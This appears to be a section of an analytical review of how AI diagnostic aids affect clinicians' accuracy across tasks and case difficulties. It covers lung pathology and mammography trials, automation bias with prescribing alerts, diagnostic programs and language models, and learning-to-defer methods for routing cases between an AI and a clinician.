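A trial in lung pathology found much larger gains (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*). Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital diagnosed 658 cases from microscope slides, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. Half of the pathologists, chosen at random, used the AI first. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it.

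The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, shows what share of the pathologists' errors disappeared with AI.

| Task | Pathologists alone | With AI | AI alone | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant, during surgery | 76.8% | 88.0% | 98.0% | 48% |
| Origin of a metastasis | 78.4% | 90.1% | 95.6% | 54% |
| Primary tumour or metastasis | 79.7% | 89.3% | 97.7% | 47% |
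| Type of lung cancer | 90.1% | 95.1% | 98.9% | 51% |

With AI, pathologists improved by 5 percentage points on the task they did best alone and by 10 to 12 points on the others. AI removed about half of the errors in every task, so the gain was larger on the harder tasks, where pathologists made more errors alone.

The pattern is the same when the pathologists are grouped by experience. The four juniors gained 12.5 points and the four seniors 4.4. The juniors started with an error rate of about 24% and the seniors with 9%, so AI again removed about half of the errors in each group.

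Where could gains this large come from? Let *b* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right and *c* the share in which only the clinician is right. If the clinician switches to the AI's answer in a fraction *w*₁ of the first group and *w*₀ of the second, then

change in accuracy = *w*₁*b* − *w*₀*c*.

The difference *b* − *c* is the AI's accuracy minus the clinician's. If clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are equal, and the change in accuracy is *b* − *c* times the rate of switching.

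In the lung trial, the AI alone was right in 15.1% of readings and the pathologist alone in 0.6%. Pathologists switched to the AI's answer in 59% of the readings where only the AI was right and 35% of those where only they were right. That implies an accuracy gain of 8.8 percentage points, close to the 8.5 observed. They also changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the AI's advice. They were not especially good at spotting the AI's mistakes. When it was wrong, they ended up with its answer 77.5% of the time, though in most of those cases they had also been wrong without it. The harm was small because the AI was wrong in only 2.3% of readings.

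The same AI might help less at other hospitals. The hospital that ran the trial also supplied training slides, and the model was sometimes less accurate elsewhere. For telling primary tumours from metastases in surgical specimens, its AUC (1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing) was 0.09 lower at one outside hospital and 0.12 lower at another.

### Harder tasks and harder cases

The difficulty of a task, meaning how badly clinicians do on it on average, is separate from the difficulty of a case within it. Working out where a metastasis came from is a harder task than identifying the type of a lung cancer, but some metastases are easy to trace and some lung cancers are hard to classify.

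An AI could be much better than clinicians at a hard task and still fail on the hardest cases within it. People may find a task hard because they see few examples of it, whereas software can train on thousands. But software, like a clinician, has too little information when a tissue sample is tiny or an image is blurred. Comparing hard tasks with easy ones is therefore a poor guide to how AI performs on hard cases.

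Guo, Zhang and colleagues also split the cases within each task into thirds by how many of the eight pathologists had got them wrong without AI, and then into three groups by the AI's confidence. The pathologists did not see the confidence scores.

| Cases | Pathologists alone | With AI | AI alone | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest third | 60.4% | 80.1% | 94.1% | +19.6 |
| Middle third | 90.0% | 95.8% | 99.1% | +5.9 |
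| Easiest third | 99.2% | 99.1% | 100.0% | −0.1 |
| AI least confident | 77.0% | 87.0% | 93.8% | +10.1 |
| AI fairly confident | 85.8% | 93.3% | 100.0% | +7.5 |
| AI most confident | 88.0% | 95.5% | 100.0% | +7.5 |

In the first three rows, nearly all the benefit seems to be on hard cases, but regression to the mean exaggerates the contrast with easy ones because the researchers sorted the cases by the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones. They had no independent ratings of difficulty and describe this measure as a proxy.

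We can estimate how large the exaggeration could be by assuming that each reading is an independent draw and that true difficulty varies smoothly between cases (a beta distribution). This model fits the error rates in all three groups well. It implies that accuracy on a fresh unaided reading would rise from 60% to about 68% on the hardest third and fall from 99% to about 94% on the easiest. The gains from AI would then be roughly 12 points on the hardest third, 8 on the middle and 6 on the easiest.

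The actual exaggeration is probably smaller, because the same pathologists read the cases both times and people tend to repeat their mistakes. The gain on the hardest third is therefore probably between 12 and 20 points. At either end of that range, AI added more correct diagnoses on hard cases than on easy ones.

The rows for AI confidence avoid the problem because the cases were sorted without using the pathologists' answers. Pathologists alone did worst on the cases where the AI was least confident, so its confidence is a rough guide to what is hard for people. The gain in points was again largest in this group, but AI removed only about 44% of the errors, compared with 63% in the most confident group. AI also multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by less in the least confident group (2.1) than in the most confident group (3.1).

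Whether the AI in this trial helped more on hard cases thus depends on whether help is measured per case or per mistake. It corrected more mistakes per hundred hard cases because there were more to correct, but any given mistake was less likely to be corrected if the AI also found the case hard. All 15 cases that the AI got wrong were in its least confident group, and 13 of them were in the hardest third for pathologists. It made so few errors that it was still 34 points ahead of the pathologists on that third.

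By contrast, CAD did no better than the less discriminating readers on the difficult cancers in the British trial, so those readers had almost nothing to gain by following it.

### General radiologists and breast specialists

American screening data allow a similar comparison of reader groups in ordinary practice. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared 577,742 mammograms read before and after five community practices introduced AI in 2022. Sixty of the radiologists were generalists, and 35 had specialist training in breast or women's imaging. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

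Generalists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 women before the change and 4.99 after it. Specialists' detection rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which was not statistically significant (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The generalists' recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%, or roughly a dozen extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

A significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other do not prove that the two rises differ. A rough calculation from the published odds ratios and confidence intervals gives a *p*-value of about 0.04 for the difference, which is borderline evidence that generalists gained more. McCabe and colleagues divided the radiologists by training, not by earlier results, so regression to the mean is not a concern.

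It is less clear that the AI's marks caused the gain, because the new workflow also included a "Safeguard Review". If the AI rated a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast imaging expert also examined it and could ask the radiologist to reconsider. A specialist's second opinion would probably help generalists more than specialists, regardless of how they used the AI's marks. Radiologists also knew about the review, and McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected recall decisions. The study also had no data on interval cancers, so it cannot show how sensitivity changed.

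Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the study by McCabe and colleagues with the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers with AI found far fewer cancers. He argues that the human reader explains why the results differ. The choice of cases may be enough to explain it, since detection in the eye-tracking experiment fell on cancers that the AI had missed, whereas McCabe and colleagues counted every cancer found in screening.

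A small reader study also found larger gains for readers who were further behind the AI. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), six radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to mammograms. The study scored them by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight. The AI alone scored 52.9%. Radiologists with six to ten years' experience rose from 46.1% to 56.4% with its help, and those with more than ten years rose from 51.1% to 55.0%. With only six radiologists across three levels of experience, though, one unusual reader could produce the difference in gains.

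### Better than the clinician but worse than the AI

In these studies, AI tends to help most where it outperforms the reader by the widest margin. That seems to contradict the best-known review of the subject, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found gains from combining people with AI when the people were better than the AI alone, and losses when the AI was better.

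But Vaccaro and colleagues applied the stricter test of comparing each human-AI combination with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The lung trial would fail that test, because pathologists with AI were 6.0 points less accurate than the AI alone.

On average, the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did slightly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been inflated by chance, and using it as the standard makes the combination look a little worse.

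*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents update as new studies appear, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. In its latest run, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61).

The formula above helps explain the pattern. If people followed good and bad advice equally often, their accuracy with AI would always lie between their own accuracy and the AI's, so they would do worse than the better of the two whenever the two differed. Since Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were more accurate than the AI, those people must have accepted its advice more readily when it was right. Where the AI was more accurate, people overruled it too often when it was right and they were wrong.

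When clinicians will make the decision anyway, the most important comparison is between their performance with and without AI. Comparing aided clinicians with the AI alone matters when a hospital could let the AI decide. Both reviews compare whole experiments, so neither can show whether people gain more from AI on the hard cases within a task.

### Which studies tested case difficulty?

Few studies of modern AI report clinicians' results by case difficulty, and the main ones here provide only indirect or partial evidence.

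| Study | What it compared | Evidence on case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Readers by skill and experience; small and large AI errors | None directly |
| Martin | Readers by accuracy and calibration | None |
| Guo, Zhang and colleagues | Tasks, readers and cases | Results for each third, but no interaction test |
| McCabe and colleagues | Generalists and specialists | None |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Experiments in which people or AI did better alone | None |

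Guo, Zhang and colleagues come closest to answering this question. They divided cases into thirds by difficulty and estimated odds ratios for the effect of AI of 2.94 in the hardest third and 2.79 in the middle third, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The easiest third had too few errors for an estimate. On the odds scale, these results show no sign that AI helped more on the hardest cases than on the middle ones, even though regression to the mean would tend to make the benefit look larger on the hardest.

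The AI rollout that McCabe and colleagues studied also allows a rougher comparison, by breast density. Radiology Business' *RadNet touts results from largest real-world analysis of AI-powered breast cancer screening* reports that cancer detection was 22.7% higher with AI among women with dense breasts. Axente (2026), writing for the software's maker in *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, reports a 21.6% increase for all women. These figures are too close to suggest that AI helped more in dense breasts, and both include the effect of the second expert's review.

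Other researchers have tested the AI alone on difficult cases. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that predicts from ordinary biopsy slides whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors. The model did about as well on difficult biopsies as on all biopsies. At one hospital, its AUC was 0.841 on biopsies that pathologists had flagged as having too little tissue and 0.835 overall. At another, it was 0.828 on biopsies where pathologists had wanted more information and 0.829 overall.

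So this AI did not get worse on cases that pathologists had called difficult. But pathologists usually determine receptor status with a separate stain, and a biopsy that is hard to diagnose by eye is not necessarily one whose receptor status is hard for the AI to predict. The comparison also did not test what a pathologist would have done with the AI's answer.

A more direct test may already be possible with Collab-CXR. Martin's analysis includes 8,500 radiologist-patient pairs, an average of about 26 unaided readings per patient. Researchers could use half of the radiologists to measure how hard each X-ray is and the other half to measure what AI changes.

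## Does difficulty matter in the same way for prescribing and diagnostic advice?

A CAD prompt shows a reader where to look. Prescribing and diagnostic aids use text and data, such as symptoms, test results and current medicines, to propose an answer, for example that a drug is dangerous for the patient or that the patient may have a particular disease.

A hard image may contain too little information for anyone to judge it, but a hard written case often contains enough for a doctor who knows the disease or the drug. Software that stores knowledge of diseases and drugs might therefore help most on the cases people find hardest. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly predicts that AI should help most where it improves clinicians' access to knowledge without adding to their mental load, but notes that none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly.

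### Correct and incorrect prescribing alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues show how strongly people follow an aid that proposes answers. In their experiment, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree used a simulated prescribing system for nine patients. For each patient, the students received a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient.

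The system gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against a built-in drug reference.

The researchers also varied the complexity of the scenarios. A low-complexity scenario had three medicines and three other pieces of information, such as an allergy or a test result. A high-complexity scenario had eight medicines and nine other pieces of information. (Some low-complexity scenarios also included an interruption, which made no significant difference.)

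| Students' error | Complexity | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Low | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | High | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | Low | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | High | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented more than 80% of the dangerous prescriptions at both levels of complexity. CAD prompts had a much weaker effect in the British trial, where readers missed correctly prompted cancers about 11% less often with CAD than without it. One likely reason is that a prescribing alert identifies the problem, whereas a reader still has to interpret the area CAD marks. The students also saw about as many correct alerts as false ones, while most CAD prompts are false.

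Incorrect alerts did a great deal of harm. But every missing alert came with a false alert about another medicine, so the experiment does not show how students respond to a missing alert alone. Students who acted on the false alert may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking.

If students always responded to alerts as they did in this study, alerts would reduce dangerous prescriptions overall as long as the system flagged more than about 47% of them in simple scenarios, or 41% in complex ones. That calculation leaves out false alerts, which about two-thirds of the time led students to withhold a medicine the patient needed.

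The participants were students working on simulated patients, and every list included a dangerous medicine, so the percentages do not predict error rates on a hospital ward.

### Complex scenarios were not harder

Lyell and colleagues conclude that complexity had no effect on automation bias, but their complex scenarios were hardly more difficult than the simple ones. Without alerts, students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 48.3% of complex scenarios and 45.8% of simple ones (*p* = 0.75). The researchers acknowledge that this small difference limited what they could learn about complexity, so the study does not settle whether case difficulty matters.

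The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable interaction between scenario complexity and the effect of wrong alerts. The increase in dangerous prescriptions from incorrect alerts was 6.7 percentage points smaller in complex scenarios than in simple ones, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 23 points smaller to 10 points larger. The effect of false alerts on withholding safe medicines was 14 points smaller in complex scenarios, which is borderline significant. Most of that difference arose because students without alerts withheld more safe medicines in complex scenarios.

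The harm may have varied more by type of error. With incorrect alerts, students missed 60 drug interactions, up from 28, while the wrong doses they missed rose less, from 55 to 72. A re-analysis could sort the nine scenarios by how often students made errors without alerts, since there were about 36 unaided attempts at each, but with so few scenarios it could detect only a strong pattern.

Lyell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that did vary difficulty, a 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues. General practitioners chose drugs for patients in written scenarios, before and after seeing computer advice. A panel of practitioners had rated the scenarios' difficulty, and unaided accuracy differed significantly between the medium and difficult ones. Difficulty had no effect on commission errors, in which a doctor follows wrong advice.

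This is some evidence that wrong advice is no more harmful on hard cases. But fewer doctors start with the right answer on a hard case, so if wrong advice overturned the same number of correct answers on hard and easy cases, it overturned a larger share of them on the hard ones.

### How much effort it takes to check advice

Complexity in the prescribing experiment was closer to what Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity, the amount of work it takes to check an aid's output (*Automation bias and verification complexity*, 2017). Hondrich and Ruschemeier explain that it is measured by counting the steps a person needs to acquire, transform, interpret and use the relevant information (*Bias through Verifiability*, 2023).

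Verification complexity, meaning how hard the advice is to check, differs from case difficulty. A doctor may never think of acute intermittent porphyria, a rare cause of severe abdominal pain, but if software suggests it, a urine test during an attack can usually confirm it or rule it out. Conversely, a doctor familiar with each of eight medicines may still need to consider 28 pairs to confirm that none of them interact, compared with three pairs for three medicines.

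A false alert also takes less checking than a missing one. It names one medicine, so a student can check it by reading one page of the drug reference, however many medicines are on the list. When an alert is missing, the student has to check every medicine to find the problem. Greater complexity should therefore make missing alerts more harmful without making false alerts harder to detect. The experiment found no sign of this, since students with incorrect alerts prescribed the dangerous medicine slightly less often in complex scenarios.

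Lyell and Coiera's review is the main evidence that verification complexity matters. They selected 40 studies from 890 papers, six of them in health care, in which people could check the automation and do the task themselves. The review found automation bias even when people had only one task, although many researchers had believed it occurred only when people had several at once. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis and had high verification complexity. However, few of the studies reported a significance test against people working without the aid, and tasks that are laborious to check may differ in other ways.

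A study by Bailey and Scerbo, which Lyell and colleagues cite in their prescribing paper, varied how much work checking took within one kind of task. Participants monitored either gauges with marked danger zones or raw numbers whose critical values they had to remember. They did worse with the raw numbers.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used computer logs from the prescribing experiment to see how students checked. Students who opened the drug reference spent 33.6% of their time reading it in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. Based on median completion times, both come to about one minute of reading, or roughly 18 seconds per medicine in simple scenarios and 8 seconds in complex ones.

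One possible explanation for why this less thorough checking did not lead to more errors is that students opened the page for the dangerous medicine about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones. They may have guessed which medicines were worth checking. The researchers suggest instead that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce automation bias.

The alerts reduced checking. Without alerts, students spent 34% of their time on the reference, compared with 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with incorrect ones. They were also less likely to open the page for the dangerous medicine when the system had failed to flag it.

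The researchers reported that 35% of students who opened the right page still made the error without alerts, and 46% did with incorrect alerts. Among students who read the page that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% still withheld the safe medicine. Making advice easy to check is therefore not enough to prevent these errors. Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that checking also depends on the user's motivation and circumstances, and that the weakest of these factors limits the rest.

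Researchers disagree about whether reducing clinicians' mental load would help. Lyell and Coiera recommend it based on their review. But in the prescribing experiment, students who missed the dangerous medicine experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. This suggests that many missed it because they put in too little effort, not because the task overwhelmed them.

### Diagnostic lists on deliberately hard cases

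*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) provides the best early evidence on hard diagnostic cases. The study tested ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), two programs that take a patient's findings and return a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The 216 participants were equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students at three American academic centres. Each diagnosed nine difficult cases from a pool of 36 based on real patients. For each case, participants listed their own diagnoses, consulted one of the programs and then made a second list.

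The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of participants' first lists and 45.4% of their second. After consultation, participants added it in 232 cases (12.0%) and removed it in 117 (6.0%). They therefore added it in 20% of the cases where their first list lacked it, and removed it in 15% of the cases where their first list included it.

These results differ from the pattern in mammography, where CAD seemed to give little or no help on difficult cancers. But Friedman and colleagues had no group that reconsidered each case without a program, so some of the gains and losses may have come from a second look. The study also had no easy cases for comparison, so it cannot show whether the programs helped more on hard ones.

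If doctors gained and lost correct diagnoses at the same rates on easier cases, consulting the programs would do net harm once doctors were right more than about 56% of the time on their own, because they would have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. But the rates would probably change, because on easy cases the programs should list the correct diagnosis more often and doctors should be less likely to abandon their own correct answers.

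Students gained more than residents and faculty, although the evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.048). They may have gained more because they knew less, or because they were better at recognising when they needed help. Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* reports on another study by Friedman, which compared doctors' confidence with their accuracy. Students correctly judged whether they were right in 78% of cases, compared with 63% for residents and 64% for faculty. This fits Martin's finding that radiologists with better-calibrated confidence gained more from AI when reading chest X-rays.

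In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999) gave 108 physicians a diagnostic program and written cases from three sets of eight, grouped by difficulty and by how useful the program's information was likely to be. Physicians did better on the easier cases and on those where the program could provide better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when the program displayed it, even when it also displayed irrelevant suggestions.

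A test of this question must separate a case's difficulty from the quality of the advice. But all the physicians used the program, so the results do not show how much it helped at each level of difficulty. Physicians would have done better on the easy cases than on the hard ones even without it.

In both studies, users entered the patient's findings themselves. If a doctor misses an important symptom, or leaves it out as irrelevant, the diagnostic program never receives it, so its suggestions may be worst in the cases where the doctor has already gone wrong. In mammography, by contrast, CAD analyses the whole image even if the reader overlooks the tumour.

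### Language models

Large language models can discuss almost any diagnosis and accept cases described in ordinary prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. Physicians with access scored 76%, and those without it scored 74% (*p* = 0.60). The model alone scored 92%.

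A gain of 2 points out of a possible 18 would imply that physicians adopted the model's answers only about 11% of the time, if they did so at the same rate whether the answers were right or wrong. This figure is rough because the scores measured the quality of reasoning, not just whether answers were right. Still, it is far below the 59% of readings in which pathologists in the lung trial switched when only the AI was right. The pathologists saw the AI's diagnosis for each case, whereas a physician using a chatbot has to decide what to ask and how much of the case to include. A newer model would score higher on its own, but physicians would not necessarily use it better.

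Low average use does not protect physicians from bad advice. The same review describes a trial in which some erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. The review treats this as preliminary evidence of harm. It gives both trials' results for all cases together, not by difficulty.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues that used only challenging ophthalmology cases. Clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding with a conversational AI than without one, even in cases where they abandoned a correct answer or kept a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

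False confidence may be especially harmful on hard cases. A doctor who is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, but a doctor the AI has wrongly reassured may do neither. Ong and colleagues could not test whether this effect is stronger on hard cases, because their study had no easy cases for comparison.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also cites Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous cases and rare conditions. This seems to conflict with Goddard and colleagues' finding that difficulty did not affect commission errors. The two groups may be measuring different things, because clinicians make more mistakes on ambiguous cases even without advice.

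### What a missing alert or diagnosis means

In mammography, a missing prompt is good evidence against an easily detected cancer but almost no evidence against a difficult one. A missing prescribing alert can mean that the system checked for a danger and did not find it, or that it has no rule for that danger. If it has no rule, the missing alert is no evidence that the prescription is safe, because no alert would appear either way.

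Many of these gaps are predictable, unlike CAD's misses. A hospital can list the kinds of error its system checks for and tell doctors which kinds it doesn't. The students in the prescribing experiment had no such list. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera advise doctors to check unfamiliar or rarely used medicines even when no alert appears. These cases are likely to be hard for the doctor, and they will also be hard for the system if its rules mainly cover common medicines.

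Diagnostic lists have the same kind of gaps. The version of ILIAD that Friedman and colleagues tested covered 920 diseases and QMR covered 623, and neither could suggest a disease outside its set. Rare diseases are probably left out most often, and are also the ones doctors are least likely to think of. But QMR improved participants' diagnoses more than ILIAD did, even though it covered fewer diseases.

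When a diagnostic program omits the correct diagnosis, it usually still lists others, and a doctor may settle on a plausible but wrong one. The same is true of language models, which nearly always suggest something. Harm on hard diagnostic cases is therefore more likely to come from accepting a wrong answer than from wrongly concluding that nothing is there, as a mammography reader may do when the software shows no prompt.

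The mammography pattern carries over only in part to prescribing and diagnosis. In all three, people do better when the advice is right and worse when it is wrong. But there is no good evidence that diagnostic aids help on easy cases and harm on hard ones. Friedman and colleagues found a modest net gain on cases chosen for their difficulty.

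## How can a system decide which cases go to the clinician and which to the AI?

The aids described so far advise the clinician on every case. Under deferral, the AI decides some cases by itself and hands the others to a clinician. In principle, the AI does no harm on the kinds of cases it handles badly, because it leaves those to the clinician.

### The ideal rule

For a given case, let *p* be the chance that the AI is right and *q* the chance that the clinician is right. If all errors are equally bad and using the clinician's time has no downside, the system should hand the clinician every case in which *q* is larger than *p*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule based on the same information makes fewer errors. If a handover is as bad as a fraction *c* of an error, the system should hand over a case only if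 *q* − *p* is larger than *c*.

Whether to send a case to the clinician can depend heavily on the cost of the clinician's time. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, put the cost of a radiologist's reading at about $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, readings are worth paying for only if they prevent more than one missed diagnosis per 100 cases, or an equivalent number of false alarms.

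As an invented example, suppose that 75% of cases are easy and 25% are hard, and that the AI is right on 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The table shows what happens if the system hands all the hard cases to a clinician.

| Invented example | Clinician right on 55% of hard cases | Clinician right on 70% of hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 86.25% correct | 86.25% correct |
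| Clinician decides the hard cases | 85.00% correct | 88.75% correct |

The AI is equally unsure of the hard cases in both columns, but handing them to the clinician helps only if the clinician is right on more than 60% of them. The AI's uncertainty is therefore the wrong basis for choosing which cases to hand over when people and the AI find the same cases hard. Even if the clinician is right on 70% of the hard cases, they have to read 25 cases in every 100 to prevent 2.5 errors, or ten cases per error.

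A finer division of the cases could do better. A clinician who is right on 55% of the hard cases will be right on some that the AI gets wrong. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 82% of the hard cases, and a system that always picked the correct answer when there was one would raise total accuracy to at least 91.75%. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that a rule that only chooses between two answers can never be more accurate than such a system. Real systems are less accurate because they have to predict who will be right before anyone knows the diagnosis.

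How much a system can gain therefore depends on whether it can predict which cases the clinician will handle better than the AI. Ferrario summarises a result by Donahue and colleagues, who divide cases into types and assume that the clinician and AI together never do better on any type than the better of the two alone. Under that assumption, if the AI does at least as well as the clinician on every type, combining them cannot beat the AI alone.

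### A threshold on the AI's confidence

In the oldest method, which doesn't take the clinician into account, the AI decides a case if its confidence is at least 1 − *c*, where *c* is a fixed penalty for declining to answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this usually means two thresholds on the AI's score. Cases below the lower threshold count as negative, cases above the upper one count as positive, and those in between go to the clinician.

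*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that setting a fixed penalty for passing a case to the clinician amounts to assuming that the clinician does equally well on every case. Its example is an AI that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rule that passes on every case above a set level of uncertainty would send possible melanomas of this kind to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the AI should decide despite its uncertainty.

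*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* compared the methods on the task of identifying patients with other illnesses from medical records. Handing patients over to clinicians based on the AI's uncertainty alone helped only slightly. Two methods that learned when to hand over raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, from 0.70 to 0.82, while handing over 54% and 49% of patients. If that score covers only the patients the AI kept, part of the rise comes from handing over the hard cases, and it does not show that the patients handed over got better diagnoses.

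### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues instead train the AI on the errors of the whole system. For each case, let *s* be 1 if the system hands it to the clinician and 0 if the AI decides. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

system loss = sum over cases of [(1 − *s*) × AI's loss + *s* × clinician's loss].

Each case adds only the loss of whoever decides it. Unlike in the threshold method, the clinician's loss varies from case to case, so the training data must include clinicians' decisions as well as the true diagnoses.

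If the loss simply counts errors, standard training methods cannot minimise it. They work by making many small adjustments to the model, and most small adjustments leave the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replaced the count with a smoother loss. Their network treats "defer" as an extra answer alongside the possible diagnoses and divides a total of 1 among all the answers. The answer with the largest share wins. The loss on a case is

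loss = −log(share given to the true diagnosis) − *k* × log(share given to "defer"),

where *k* is 1 if the clinician got the case right and 0 if not. When the clinician was wrong, the network can lower its loss only by giving more to the true diagnosis. When the clinician was right, it can also lower its loss by giving more to "defer".

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the share for each diagnosis becomes its probability divided by 1 + *q*, and the share for "defer" becomes *q* / (1 + *q*), where *q* is the probability that the clinician is right. "Defer" therefore has the largest share exactly when the clinician is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. In one hard case from the invented example, the two possible diagnoses have probabilities of 60% and 40%.

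| Clinician's chance of being right | Share for likelier diagnosis | Share for other diagnosis | Share for "defer" | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.35 | AI |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | Clinician |

A simpler way to apply the ideal rule is to train a diagnostic model as usual, train another model to predict when the clinician will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this can fail if the diagnostic model is too simple to do well on every kind of case. In their illustration, the clinician is always right about the larger of two groups of patients, and the model can only separate diagnoses with a straight line. A line fitted to all the patients does badly on both groups, but if the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the larger group can go to the clinician and the line can be fitted to the smaller one.

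But their own guarantee has a similar weakness. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and other colleagues showed in 2023 that minimising the earlier losses may fail to find a perfect combination of model and deferral rule, even when one exists within the limited set of models considered. They proposed a loss that avoids this problem but could not prove that it also kept the original guarantee.

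Recent theory extends deferral to several clinicians or models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers training the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together, as well as adding a rule to a finished model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also deals with several experts, and cites work on groups of experts that change over time. Hospitals need such methods because their staff change and their clinicians differ in skill.

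### Predicting which cases doctors will disagree about

Another approach is to predict how hard a case is for people. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. Most images had one to three grades each. For more than 20% of the images, doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

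The researchers measured disagreement as the probability that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared shares of doctors choosing each grade).

They then compared two ways of predicting disagreement. The indirect method trains a model to predict the distribution of grades and calculates disagreement from that distribution. The direct method trains a model to predict disagreement itself. The direct method was better at identifying images with high disagreement, with an AUC of 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for the indirect method and 76.6% for an improved version of it.

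The indirect method tends to overestimate disagreement because doctors know things about the patient that the image does not show. Suppose two patients have identical images but different medical histories, and every doctor gives one patient a grade of 1 and the other a grade of 3. The doctors agree about both patients, but a model given only the image predicts an even split between the grades, which implies 50% disagreement, while a model trained directly on disagreement would correctly predict zero.

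A hospital could use these predictions to choose patients for a second opinion. They are less useful for choosing between a clinician and an AI, because doctors can agree on a wrong answer. Raghu and colleagues partly addressed this with a smaller set of images where doctors had discussed their grades and reached a consensus. The direct models were also better at finding images where individual doctors' grades differed from that consensus. But even a perfect prediction of the doctors' errors would give only *q*, and the ideal rule also needs *p*.

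### CoDoC

Many hospitals buy AI software that they cannot retrain. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022; journal version 2023). CoDoC uses only the diagnostic AI's score to decide whether to hand a case to the clinician. To learn when to do so, it needs past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

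Suppose the AI's score is high enough for it to call a case positive. Handing the case over changes the result only if the clinician calls it negative, which corrects a false alarm if the patient is healthy but misses the disease if the patient is ill. CoDoC's objective therefore implies handing over positive calls when

(1 − *λ*) × *f*(score, clinician says negative | healthy) > *λ* × *f*(score, clinician says negative | diseased).

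Here *f* is how common that combination of score and opinion is among healthy or diseased patients, and *λ* is the weight on sensitivity relative to specificity. When the AI calls a case negative, the formula compares the diseases the clinician would catch with the false alarms they would raise.

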